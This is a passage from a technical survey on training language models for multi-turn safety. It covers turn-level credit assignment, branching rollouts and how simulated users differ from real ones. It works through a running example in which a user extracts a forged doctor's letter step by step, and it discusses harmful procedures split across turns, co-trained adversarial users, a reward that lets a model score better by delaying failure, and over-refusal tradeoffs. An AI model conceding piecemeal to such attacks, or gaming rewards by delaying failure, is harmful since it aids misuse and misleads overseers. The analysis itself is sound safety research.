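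*ShallowDefend* does not fully replicate MTSA. Its version continues conversations from safe rewrites and fits the difference in future reward with DPO instead of the squared loss. It also uses the same data for every method, which removes much of the benefit MTSA gets from a red-team model that adapts over several rounds. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the value of pairs with simulated endings than about co-training.

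*ShallowDefend*'s method was safer than all of these on both models, although it trains only the final turn. *ShallowDefend* argues that earlier turns in an attack are mostly harmless and easy to answer, so rewarding every turn would mainly teach the model to handle easy cases. This is a reasonable objection to scoring each reply separately. It applies less to branching, which scores an early reply only by its effect on the ending, but many early branches will end the same way and teach the model little. The result does not show that early replies are unimportant, because the method differs from the others in several ways. For example, it instructs the model to assess the user's intent and write down a decision before each reply. Those instructions, without any training, raised Qwen's safety from 46.1% to 71.8%.

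### Later work with branching

Methods published since REFUEL and MTPO (both 2024) have extended the idea of comparing continuations of a shared history. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with a simulated user that also learns. A coach tries to help clients change unhealthy habits. At a chosen turn, the coach writes three replies, the client gives three responses to each, and this repeats until the conversation has branched into 81 endings. A judge scores each of the coach's replies on three skills, and each reply also gets credit for the replies that follow it.

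The coach then trains with DPO on pairs in which one reply is at least as good as the other on every skill and better on at least one. The client trains on the reverse preferences, so it learns to say things the coach handles badly. Using the same rule to select pairs for safety training would avoid the need to choose weights for safety and helpfulness, but it would discard every pair in which one reply is safer and the other more helpful. Those are often the cases where a trainer most needs to set a priority.

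Co-training the coach and client made a large difference. When tested with a difficult client from the eighth round of training, the co-trained coach scored 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for a coach trained with a frozen client and 2.57 for one given only supervised training. With the frozen client, the judge's scores for different replies soon became too similar to produce useful preference pairs. The comparison favored the co-trained coach because the test client came from its own training run. With three other kinds of client, the co-trained coach did slightly better than a prompted GPT-5.5 on two and slightly worse on the third. The task was health coaching, and none of the clients wanted anything the coach should refuse.

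*Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a similar tree for agents in a software environment. The method saves the environment's state at steps where the policy is uncertain, then restores it to try other actions. It compares each action's result with the average of the alternatives from the same point, instead of comparing separate rollouts as GRPO does.

Branching also leaves some technical problems unsolved. *RTPO* (2026) points out that REFUEL updates its histories as the policy changes, but does not address differences between the model's input during a rollout and the text the training program later reconstructs. These differences arise, for example, when a chat format deletes earlier reasoning. REFUEL's loss would then compute the reply's log-probabilities using a different history from the one the policy had when it wrote the reply.

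## Assigning credit to individual turns

Credit assignment means working out which replies made a conversation go well or badly, since a score for the finished conversation doesn't show this. REFUEL does it by branching, which requires generating extra conversations. The methods below are mostly designed to avoid that.

### A concession at turn 2

Suppose the exchange about the doctor's letter lasts four turns. In rollout A, the assistant declines at turn 1. At turn 2 it declines again but lists what such letters contain. At turn 3 it answers a harmless question about sick leave, and at turn 4 it turns the list into a letter. Rollout B has the same first reply, but at turn 2 the assistant declines without giving the list, and the user never gets the letter. A judge scores each reply on its own, giving 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. Rollout A gets 1, 1, 1, 0 and rollout B gets 1, 1, 1, 1.

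The table shows the training signal for each reply in rollout A under five schemes. For schemes that compare the rollouts, the signal is the difference from their average, not divided by the standard deviation. Rollout B gets the same signals with the opposite sign.

| Scheme | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole conversation | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
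| Separate score for each turn | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Return from each turn onward | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Learned value estimate | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Branching at turn 2 | none | −0.5 | none | none |

In the first row, each conversation gets the score of its worst reply, so A scores 0, B scores 1 and the average is 0.5. Scoring each reply separately penalizes only the letter, so the list gets no training signal, even though it made the letter easy to ask for.

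The returns are 3, 2, 1 and 0 in rollout A and 4, 3, 2 and 1 in rollout B. A is one point lower at every turn, so using returns penalizes the list in turn 2 but also the first reply, which is identical in both rollouts. Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, doesn't fix this. If a reward's weight halves with each further turn, A's four signals become about −0.06, −0.13, −0.25 and −0.5, so the penalty on turn 2 shrinks along with the penalty on turn 1.

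In this pair, the penalty on the first reply has no net effect, because rollout B raises the probability of the same words by as much as rollout A lowers it. In a real group, the model samples each first reply separately, so the wordings differ and the updates don't cancel. One good refusal becomes less likely and another more likely because of what happened at turn 2. These errors average out over many groups, but they slow learning.

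In the fourth row, a critic predicts the probability that the conversation will end safely. Suppose it predicts 0.5 before turns 1 and 2, 0.2 after the assistant gives the list, and 0.8 if the assistant declines cleanly instead. Each reply's signal is the resulting change in this prediction, with the actual outcome replacing the prediction after the last turn. The list therefore receives −0.3 (from 0.5 to 0.2) and the letter −0.2 (from 0.2 to 0). The letter's penalty is smaller because the critic's prediction was already low. A refusal at turn 4 of the same conversation would have received +0.8.

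Branching compares the two second replies after the same history and assigns credit only to them. With one ending for each reply, the list gets a credit of −0.5. Averaged over many endings, with the same chances of 20% and 80%, its credit would be −0.3, as with the critic.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, sets out when comparing two replies by their continuations is unbiased. The program must restore the same state before each reply, and both branches must then use the same policy, judge and source of randomness. In a conversation, the state includes the simulated user's goal, instructions and any private plan as well as the text, so if a restart gives the user a new plan, the replies no longer start from the same state. Zhang treats critics' and judges' estimates as proxies until someone has checked them against actual continuations.

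### Multi-turn GRPO

The usual extension of GRPO to conversations follows the first row of the table. In the form that *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives, the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{H_i}\sum_{t=1}^{H_i}\frac{1}{|y_{i,t}|}\sum_{n}\min\big(\rho_{i,t,n}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t,n},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\right]$$

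minus the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. G is the number of conversations in the group, H_i is the number of assistant turns in conversation i, |y_{i,t}| is the length of reply t in tokens, and ρ_{i,t,n} is the probability ratio for its n-th token. The advantage A_i has no index for the turn, so every reply in a conversation gets the same one.

Dividing by H_i also affects credit. For the same A_i, each reply in a failed two-turn conversation receives half of the penalty, while each reply in a failed ten-turn conversation receives a tenth. A concession is therefore penalized less in a longer conversation.

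*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) used this kind of GRPO to train an assistant to ask clarifying questions. The paper explains that if a rollout contains one useful question and one redundant one, both get the same advantage.

### Comparing the same turn in different rollouts

An obvious refinement is to score every turn and compare turn t of one rollout with turn t of the others. *CM2* (2026), which concerns tool use, defines this turn-level advantage as

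$$A_{i,t} = \frac{r_{i,t} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{1,t},\dots,r_{G,t})}{F(r_{1,t},\dots,r_{G,t})}$$

where F is a normalizing factor, such as the standard deviation. The comparison is fair at turn 1, where every rollout has the same history. After that, the assistant's replies and the user's reactions differ. At turn 4 of the example, one assistant has its own list in front of it and a user who only wants full sentences. The other faces a user who still has nothing. Refusing is probably harder in the first case, but a refusal scores 1 in both.

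Conversations also end at different times. By turn 8, a group may contain only the rollouts with the most persistent users, and if only one is left, there is nothing to compare it with. GiGPO, a method for agents, instead groups actions taken in the same state. This works when several runs visit the same page of a shopping site, but free-form conversations rarely reach exactly the same history twice.

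In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compare replies fairly by sampling G replies from the same history at every turn. Each reply gets its own advantage plus discounted advantages from later turns and the final outcome. For H turns, this requires G^(H−1) conversations, or 4,096 for eight replies and five turns, and all conversations must have the same length.

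They tested the method on a two-turn task, which is short enough for it to be practical. A 7-billion-parameter model searches Wikipedia and then answers. With a reward for the final answer only, the model stopped using the search tool and got no answers right. It got 33.5% right when search and answer rewards were merged into one score, and 50.1% when each turn received separate credit. The improvement from 0% to 33.5% shows the value of the extra rewards, and only the improvement from 33.5% to 50.1% isolates the effect of how the method assigned them.

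*TL-GRPO* (2026) avoids the exponential growth in replies. It generates one conversation and samples a group of alternative replies at each turn, which takes no more replies than ordinary GRPO. But it never continues the conversation from these alternatives, so it depends on an immediate reward for each reply. In the example, the judge would give both second replies a score of 1, so the list would again get no training signal.

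### MICA

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, accept that the histories differ and combine two imperfect comparisons. Their task is emotional support. A judge tracks what the user still needs as a point in three dimensions, and the reward r_t is the amount by which the assistant's reply reduces the distance to a state in which those needs are met. The advantage is

$$A_{i,t} = \tfrac12\,\frac{R_{i,t}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t} + \tfrac12\,\frac{r_{i,t}-\mu}{\sigma}$$

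R_{i,t} is the discounted return from turn t. The first term compares it with the returns of other rollouts at the same turn, using their mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t. The second term compares the immediate reward with all the immediate rewards in the group. MICA normalizes returns separately at each turn because they vary systematically with the turn number, whereas immediate rewards do not.

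If we put the plain safety scores from the example into this formula without discounting, turns 1 to 3 of rollout A each get −0.31 and turn 4 gets −1.82. The harmful answer gets the largest penalty, but the concession is penalized no more than the identical first reply. MICA needs a reward that reflects the concession when it happens. For safety, a judge might estimate how close the user is to having what they need to cause harm. The reward at turn 2 would then be negative.

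When the reward for each turn is the reduction in distance, the undiscounted rewards from turn t onward add up to the distance before turn t minus the final distance, because the distances in between cancel. The assistant therefore can't gain by making the user worse and then better. But the problem of unequal histories remains. If two rollouts end equally well, the one whose user was worse off before turn 3 has the higher return from turn 3, even if both replies at that turn were equally good.

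The next table gives scores on EMPA, a test of long emotional-support conversations. GRPO used the same number of rollouts as MICA and the same rewards, summed over each conversation. "Immediate rewards" is a version of the algorithm REINFORCE++ that credits each turn with only its own reward. The trained models' scores are averages of three runs.

| Model | Original | GRPO | Immediate rewards | MICA |
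|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

MICA beat GRPO by 8 to 30 points. Immediate rewards alone account for two fifths to three quarters of that lead, depending on the model, so much of the benefit came from crediting each reply with its visible effect. Crediting replies this way might help less in safety, where a concession often has no visible effect at first.

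Replacing the training judge with either of two others changed the average EMPA score by at most 2.7 points. However, Zhang and colleagues built the training environment from EMPA. The gains over GRPO were much smaller on two other tests of emotional intelligence, about 1 to 3 points. None of these tests measured safety.

### Learned values and VETTA

A critic can compare a reply with what the model was likely to achieve from the same history, even if no other rollout shares that history. *Turn-PPO* (2025) trains one to make a prediction once per turn instead of once per token. The standard way to turn these predictions into advantages, generalized advantage estimation, is

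$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$$

V(s_t) is the predicted return from history s_t, γ is the discount, and λ controls how much later prediction errors affect the credit given to earlier turns. The fourth row of the opening table uses γ = 1 and λ = 0, so each reply is credited only with the change in predicted return that immediately follows it. With λ = 0.95, the same predictions give about −0.46, −0.48, −0.19 and −0.20, so the harmless first reply is penalized nearly as much as the reply that gives the list. A low λ isolates that concession only if the critic already predicts a low return once the list has been given. Raising λ reduces the reliance on the critic but brings back the weakness of plain returns.

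Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, combine turn-level credit with credit for individual tokens. One critic makes both kinds of prediction, and the advantage of the n-th token in turn t is

$$A_{t,n} = A^{\mathrm{turn}}_t + \alpha\big(A^{\mathrm{tok}}_{t,n} - \overline{A}^{\,\mathrm{tok}}_t\big)$$

where the bar means the average over the tokens of that reply. The turn-level part sets the average credit for the reply, and the token-level part only moves credit around within it. The second reply in rollout A shows why this could matter for safety. It contains a sound refusal followed by a harmful list, and a penalty on the whole reply would make the refusal less likely too.

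The tests involved household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld), a visual box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban) and simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld). The models had 3 billion parameters for Sokoban and 7 billion for the other two.

| Method | ALFWorld success (%) | Sokoban success, reward mainly at the end (%) | ScienceWorld success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6 | 28.7 | 38.1 |
| GiGPO | 90.2 | 63.8 | 40.2 |
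| Turn-PPO | 94.3 | 78.1 | 50.7 |
| VETTA | 95.5 | 84.9 | 52.2 |

Turn-PPO already achieved most of the improvement over GRPO, so these results support turn-level values more strongly than the token-level addition. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the larger model reached 76.0% with VETTA and 75.2% with GiGPO. The smaller gaps could be due to chance, because the reported spread comes from sampling a trained model three times and doesn't capture variation between training runs.

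Adding the two kinds of credit together gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 55.0% success on WebShop. Subtracting the average of the token part before adding them raised success to 72.8%.

Critics had fallen out of favor partly because of the compute they require, but VETTA's critic needs only the first 2 of the model's 28 layers. This cut the time spent on the critic by 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop, and success was higher than with all 28 layers.

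Prediction is harder for a critic in safety training, because it has to learn how a user will exploit a reply, and its predictions go out of date when the red-team model trains too. Guo and colleagues chose branching for MTSA because they thought critics often predicted poorly over several turns. No one has yet tested whether VETTA's critic would do better against a manipulative user.

### SaFeR-Steer's trajectory-consistent reward

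The abstract of *SaFeR-Steer* describes a reward that uses the minimum and average safety of the trajectory "to propagate late-turn failures to earlier turns". The formula in the method section is narrower. If s_j is the safety score at turn j, the reward at turn t is

$$\tilde r_t = \alpha \min_{j\le t} s_j + (1-\alpha)\,\frac1t\sum_{j=1}^{t}s_j$$

The minimum and the average cover only the turns up to t, so a failure at turn 4 doesn't change the rewards for turns 1 to 3. The failure affects the earlier replies only afterwards, when the method adds up the rewards, subtracts the group's average and applies the result to every assistant token in the conversation. Any single score for the whole conversation would make a later failure count against earlier replies in the same way.

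A late failure reduces the reward by a different amount under each of the two descriptions. The paper's table of training settings does not list α, so this example assumes α = 0.5. With that value, four safe replies receive a total reward of 4.

| Reward | Unsafe reply at turn 1 only | Unsafe reply at turn 4 only |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and average so far, as in the formula | 0.96 | 3.38 |
| Minimum and average of the whole conversation | 1.50 | 1.50 |

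Under the published formula, the model loses about 3.0 points for a failure at the first turn and only 0.6 for one at the last turn, because an early failure lowers the minimum at every later turn. This works against the stated purpose of penalizing failures late in the conversation. The model still scores higher if it never fails than if it fails late, but it can raise its score a lot just by delaying a failure.

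*SaFeR-Steer* also reports that training moved failures to later turns. It plots the share of conversations in which no reply has yet scored below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3, and this share falls more slowly for the trained models than for the original models. A lower chance of failure at every turn would also produce such curves, so they are not evidence that the reward trained the models to delay failure.

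The printed formula contains only safety scores, although the introduction describes the new terms as additions to a per-turn reward that includes usefulness and accuracy. If the code follows the formula, the reinforcement stage did not reward helpfulness directly.

Removing the trajectory-consistent reward from the smaller model's training lowered average multi-turn safety from 55.6% to 50.7%. The paper reports the lower figure as 51.1%, but the scores on the five parts of the test average 50.7%. Safety fell by 3.1 to 7.0 points across the parts, and helpfulness fell by about 5 points. The reward seems to have helped, but the ablation provides little evidence about assigning credit to individual turns, because every reply in a conversation gets the same advantage even with the reward.

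### TAD-Align's turn weights

TAD-Align, from *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, also produces one reward per conversation, with more weight on turns where safety varies between rollouts. It generates eight rollouts for each dialogue and calculates the mean and variance of the safety scores at each turn. The weights are

$$U_t = \mathrm{Var}_t\,e^{-\bar r_t}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{U_t}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

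where r̄_t is the mean safety score at turn t. The reward adds up the weighted turn scores, each consisting of the safety score plus a tenth of the helpfulness score.

For the two rollouts in the example, the variance is zero at turns 1 to 3 and 0.25 at turn 4. The weights are about 24% for each of the first three turns and 28% for the last, so the reward is close to a plain average. The weights would differ more on some other scoring scales. On any scale, though, the method gives more weight to the turn where the scores vary, which here is turn 4, the turn with the letter. The list gets no extra weight because the judge scored it as safe.

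According to the paper, the exponential term penalizes turns where the model is consistently unsafe. It can't do this when all eight rollouts have the same score, because the variance is then zero, which makes U_t zero whether the score is high or low. Even a larger weight would not help, because equal scores give GRPO no learning signal.

On eight-turn dialogues from the SafeMT test, TAD-Align reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's share of unsafe responses from 48.9% to 28.1%. Training on SPA-VL, a dataset of single-turn preferences, reduced it to 30.9%. When a GPT-4o judge compared each trained model's helpfulness with the original's and picked a winner, it preferred the TAD-Align model 63.2% of the time and the SPA-VL model 33.5% of the time. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, TAD-Align reduced refusals of harmless requests from 17.0% to 12.8% on one test and from 8.5% to 7.5% on another.

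These gains come from the whole method, which starts with supervised training on about 500 examples, roughly 60% of them refusals. Without that stage, the model improved modestly and often answered harmful questions even when it had recognized the intent. The ablation removes each of the two stages but does not test equal turn weights, so the weighting's contribution is unknown.

### Harm that no single reply contains

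Suppose a harmful procedure has three parts and a user asks for one part per turn. Each part is harmless alone, and the judge fails the conversation only if the assistant supplies all three. If it does, we could blame any of the three replies for the entire harm, because withholding any one part would have prevented it. Some methods in Zhang's survey use Shapley values to divide such joint effects. A reply's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the replies could be added, so each reply here would get a third of the blame.

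Branching gives a different answer, which depends on what the current policy does next. If the assistant supplies each of the two later parts 90% of the time, giving the first part leads to harm in 81% of conversations. If training cuts the 90% to 10%, the 81% falls to 1%. Training then puts almost no pressure on the assistant to withhold the first part, even though it may still give it out every time. The 1% is accurate for simulated conversations, but it can understate the risk if a real user can get the other two parts elsewhere.

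A judge can detect this only if it also scores partial help. *THRD* (2026), a defense that needs no training, checks each reply after the assistant has sent it and uses the result at the next turn. The rationale is that a partly helpful reply is rarely a violation in itself but shows that the conversation is moving toward harm. Used as a training reward, such a check would assign part of the penalty to the reply that helped. It would also penalize the same reply to a user with a legitimate purpose.

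### When early caution is right

A general question about medical certificates might come from a forger or from an employer who wants to recognize a forgery. Refusing the forger at turn 1 always leads to a safe outcome. If all the simulated users are forgers and the reward measures only safety, returns, critics and branching will therefore all favor refusal.

The earlier threshold for refusing depended on p, the chance that the user is harmful given the history, and w, the weight of safety. At an early turn it also depends on Δ, the increase in the chance of eventual harm if the assistant answers now, and b, the loss to a harmless user if it refuses. Refusing is better when

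$$p\,w\,\Delta > (1-p)\,b$$

If one in ten users who ask the question is a forger (p = 0.1), an answer raises the forger's chance of success by 30 percentage points (Δ = 0.3), and b = 1, then refusal is justified only when w is greater than 30. At turn 4, after the user has asked for the letter, both p and Δ are much higher.

GRPO never makes this comparison within a group, because all the rollouts in a group start from the same seed and so have the same kind of user. The balance between refusing and answering comes from adding updates across groups. Updates from harmful seeds make the model more likely to refuse the question and updates from harmless seeds make it less likely to, so the result depends on how often each kind of seed produces that opening.

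A more detailed scale could help a judge score the early turns. *Trajectory Aware Reasoning for Multi-Turn Adversarial Conversation Evaluation* (2026) separates sensitive but credible requests from conversations that are visibly heading toward harm but have not reached it. Refusing the first kind is a mistake. In the second, an ordinary answer to the current message would still contain nothing harmful, so the assistant might reasonably answer, leave out some detail or ask what the information is for.

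The judge should make that decision from the history up to the reply. If its input includes the ending, it may mark down a first answer that was sensible at the time because the user later requested a forgery. But a judge given only the earlier history can't assess what the list at turn 2 led to. Training therefore needs both the early judgment, to score caution, and continuations with harmful and harmless users, to estimate the consequences.

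## How closely simulated users match real ones

Credit assignment methods score an early reply partly by what the user does next, and in training that user is a language model. If the simulated user gives up after one refusal when many real users would ask again, the policy gets full reward for a refusal that was barely tested.

### How simulator error adds up

Besides their bound on policy shift, Wang and colleagues proved a similar one for errors in the simulated user. Let the same policy π talk to real users and to simulated ones. The simulator error after assistant turn t is

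$$\delta_t = \mathbb{E}_{(h,y)}\big\|T_{\mathrm{real}}(\cdot\mid h,y) - T_{\mathrm{sim}}(\cdot\mid h,y)\big\|_1$$

where T gives the probability of each possible next message after history h and reply y. The average is over the histories and replies that occur with real users.

The proof follows the same steps as the one for policy shift. Real and simulated histories start from the same openings, and the user's message after turn t adds at most δ_t to the distance between them. Adding up the turns gives

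$$\big|J_{\mathrm{real}}(\pi) - J_{\mathrm{sim}}(\pi)\big| \;\le\; R_{\max}\big[H\delta_0 + (H-1)\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_{H-1}\big]$$

where J is the expected return. As with policy shift, early errors count most. If the simulated user in the doctor's letter example leaves after the first refusal, training never reaches the second request, the third, or anything the assistant would have said in response.

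The bound can be tighter when the judge scores only the assistant's replies. The user's message after the last reply can't affect any of those replies, so every coefficient drops by one. With an error of 0.02 at each of five turns and R_max = 1, the limit falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The full bound applies when that last message counts toward the reward, for example when the reward is the user's satisfaction.

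Training looks for the policy with the highest return with simulated users. If each policy's returns with simulated and real users differ by at most B, the simulated return may be B too high for the chosen policy and B too low for the policy that is best with real users. The chosen policy's return with real users can therefore be up to 2B below the best policy's. The error δ_t also depends on the policy, since a simulated user that reacts realistically to the original model may react unrealistically to the trained one.

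The theorem gives only a weak numerical guarantee for current simulators. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell real from simulated users by descriptions of their behavior. Its accuracy ranged from 90.9% to 99.6% across 24 simulators. A classifier tested on equal numbers of real and simulated users can reach accuracy a only if the two distributions are at least 4a − 2 apart. Even the lowest accuracy implies a distance of at least 1.64, out of a maximum of 2. The bound then allows the expected score of a finished conversation to differ between real and simulated users by 82% or more of its full range. Some of this distance may come from the assistants, because the real users talked to a different assistant than the simulated users did.

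The measured distance between simulated and real users gives as much weight to a missing typo as to a missing threat. A simulated user that is easy to tell from a real one can still teach an assistant the right behavior, if the differences don't change which replies work best. To find out whether they do, researchers have to examine the differences and then test the trained assistants with people.

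### Measured differences

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people replace the simulated user in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Each person played a customer with one of 165 tasks, such as booking a flight under certain constraints. The researchers then ran the same tasks with the same agent and 31 simulated users. The table compares people with GPT-4o.

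| Share of user turns | People (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Short | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

Real customers used more accusatory language than simulated ones and gave less information at a time. A person might give only a first name when asking for help with a return, while a simulated customer would supply the full name, email address, order number and date at once. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Simulations using most general-purpose models overestimated the agent's performance with people.

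Four models built for user simulation or humanlike behavior had the opposite effect, producing low success rates. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor role-playing. For example, UserLM-8B, one of the four models, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A low success rate is therefore not evidence that a simulated user is realistic either.

The participants were also role-playing, and people who had really missed a flight might be angrier. Zhou and colleagues used word lists to count emotional and accusatory language across all turns, so the counts do not measure how people react to a particular mistake or refusal.

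Mehri and colleagues took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, and gave each simulated user the goal of a real one. A language model described how each user made requests, reacted, gave background and phrased messages, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. They then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, to compare how often real and simulated users fell into each cluster.

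Two samples of real users differed from each other by 0.028 in coding and 0.020 in writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest of the prompted models, differed from real users by 0.246 and 0.466. In coding, it reproduced requests for alternatives and rejections of proposed solutions fairly well. It rarely produced terse, businesslike users who gave orders, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users seldom showed.

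The policy gets no practice with a kind of user that the simulator never produces. If simulated users give thanks that real users wouldn't, this may only waste rollouts, but it can also bias the reward if the judge scores an answer higher because the user's reply is grateful, as seemed to happen in Zhang and colleagues' study of validation seekers.

One inexpensive way to reduce the divergence is to draw each conversation's simulated user from one of two models. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced it to 0.226 in coding and 0.459 in writing, lower than for either model alone. Apart from small effects of the clustering, a half-and-half mixture can't have a higher divergence than the average of the two models' divergences. It has a lower divergence than the better model only when the two models' errors differ enough to offset each other. Mixing gemma-4-31B with Claude Haiku 4.5, which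 behaves similarly, gave a higher divergence than using gemma-4-31B alone.

### What this means for training against pushback

How often users push back depends on the setting. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro label users' reactions in WildChat. About 14% of user messages after the first criticized the assistant, and about 1% praised it. They also cite a study of coding agents in which users pushed back 44% of the time. A simulated user tuned to one of these settings would complain at the wrong rate in the other.

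A policy trained only on users who insist politely may handle anger badly. It may appease the user by giving in, or it may treat the anger as a sign of bad intent. The second mistake is more likely if the ordinary users in training are polite and the attackers are rude, because rudeness then predicts harm much better than it does among real users.

A short message such as "Just write it" gives the assistant no argument to answer, so the right response depends entirely on the conversation history. If 29% of turns are short and they occur independently, about 82% of five-turn conversations contain at least one. At GPT-4o's rate of 1%, only about 5% do. A policy trained with GPT-4o as the simulated user would therefore get much more practice responding to reasons than refusing bare demands.

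Real users also leave out more information than simulated ones. GPT-4o hedged twice as often as people did, but hedging does not make a request ambiguous if the message contains every relevant fact. If a simulated user explains their purpose in the first message, it is too easy to tell whether the goal is harmful, and training provides little signal for learning when to ask what a request is for.

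Simulated customers also changed approach more than twice as often as real ones. If they do the same after a refusal, the policy will rarely train on users who simply repeat the request. This may not make training easier, because a new argument may be harder to resist than a repeated one. The customer-service results suggest what to measure in safety training, but they do not show which differences weaken a refusal.

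Asking the model to act more like a person does not reliably make it do so. Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to reflect their findings and tested them on 50 tasks. Some behaviors became more human-like, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

### Assistants tested with real people

The most direct way to test a simulated user is to train an assistant with it and see whether people prefer the result. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the assistant. They used GRPO in conversations of up to five turns, and the same two judges scored all of them. The main conditions differed only in the simulated user.

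All four simulated users were based on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The first was told to play a user with a certain goal. The second also played a user but began with a real person's opening message. The third was given a random personality, such as an impatient one. The fourth was fine-tuned on the user messages in WildChat to predict what people wrote next.

In the user study, 283 participants worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each conversation lasted at least five turns, and at each turn the participant saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose one. At least 90 participants compared each pair of assistants.

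| Comparison | First assistant's win rate (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic prompted user vs. original | 50.6 | 46.5–54.9 |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs. original | 58.1 | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs. basic prompted user | 57.3 | 53.4–61.1 |

Training with the prompted user made no detectable difference to people, but the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won about seven in twelve comparisons. Both assistants improved greatly by the judges' standards, as the next table shows. The first results column is from WildBench, a test built from difficult real requests, and the other two give the judges' scores out of 100 in new simulated conversations.

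| User in training | WildBench wins against original (%) | Score with basic prompted user | Score with a new fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | – | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Basic prompted | 55.4 | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Prompted, real opening | 59.9 | 87.6 | 74.7 |
| Prompted, varied personalities | 61.3 | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 68.4 | 88.7 | 82.8 |

The four trained assistants perform almost identically with the basic prompted user. They differ clearly only with the new user, which was fine-tuned on a later part of WildChat and which none of them had met in training. A developer who tests an assistant only with the user it trained against could therefore miss most of the difference between assistants. Testing with several other simulated users is much cheaper than a user study, and here it ranked the assistants in the same order as WildBench did.

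A larger model did not make the prompted user significantly more useful, but increasing the fine-tuned user from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate on WildBench from 67.9% to 75.0%. The benefit also varied by task. It was greatest in creative writing and role play, and not significant in mathematics or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on handling the user.

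The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user also outperformed the one trained with a prompted user by a wider margin in longer conversations. This fits the idea that errors build up over turns. However, Suh and colleagues compared conversations that ended at different lengths, and the longer ones may have involved harder requests.

In the user study, the conversation continued from whichever reply the participant chose, so each assistant soon had a history that the other had partly written. The win rates are a good comparison of the assistants' next replies, but they don't show how each would perform in a conversation containing only its own replies. In a safety study, each participant should talk to only one assistant, because otherwise one assistant's careful reply could undo the effect of the other's concession.

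Naous and colleagues found a smaller benefit from realistic users. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with several versions of a 4-billion-parameter simulated user and measured the percentage of requirements its WildBench answers met. The original model met 28.8%. When an external judge supplied the reward, training with a prompted user raised this to 39.8%, compared with 40.6% for a fine-tuned user and 41.1% for one that also learned to evaluate each reply. Most of the gain occurred with all three users. Every rollout in this experiment began with a real opening message, which had helped the prompted user in Suh and colleagues' tests.

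Both studies trained small assistants to be more helpful, but neither tested whether the assistant stuck to a refusal. The participants in the user study wanted help with ordinary writing.

### Calibration on user turns

Wang and colleagues call their way of making the simulated user more realistic calibration. Before training the assistant, they fine-tuned the simulated user on stored user messages by minimizing

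$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_{\mathrm{sim}}(u_t \mid x, y^*, h_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here u_t is the stored user message, x is the task, y* is the reference answer, h_t is the history, and a_t is the assistant's latest reply. The loss covers only the user's words, which are masked out in the assistant's own training. After calibration, the simulated user stays frozen.

A simulated user that sees the reference answer can notice the assistant's mistakes, but it can also give the answer away. Wang and colleagues report that the uncalibrated user, Qwen2.5-7B, tended to give away the correct answer and to accept wrong ones. The reward depended on the final answer or document, so the user's approval could not raise it directly. But a user that leaks the answer or ends the conversation early still changes what the assistant has to learn.

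| Training | Mathematics accuracy (%) | Editing score (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated user | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
| Calibrated user | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

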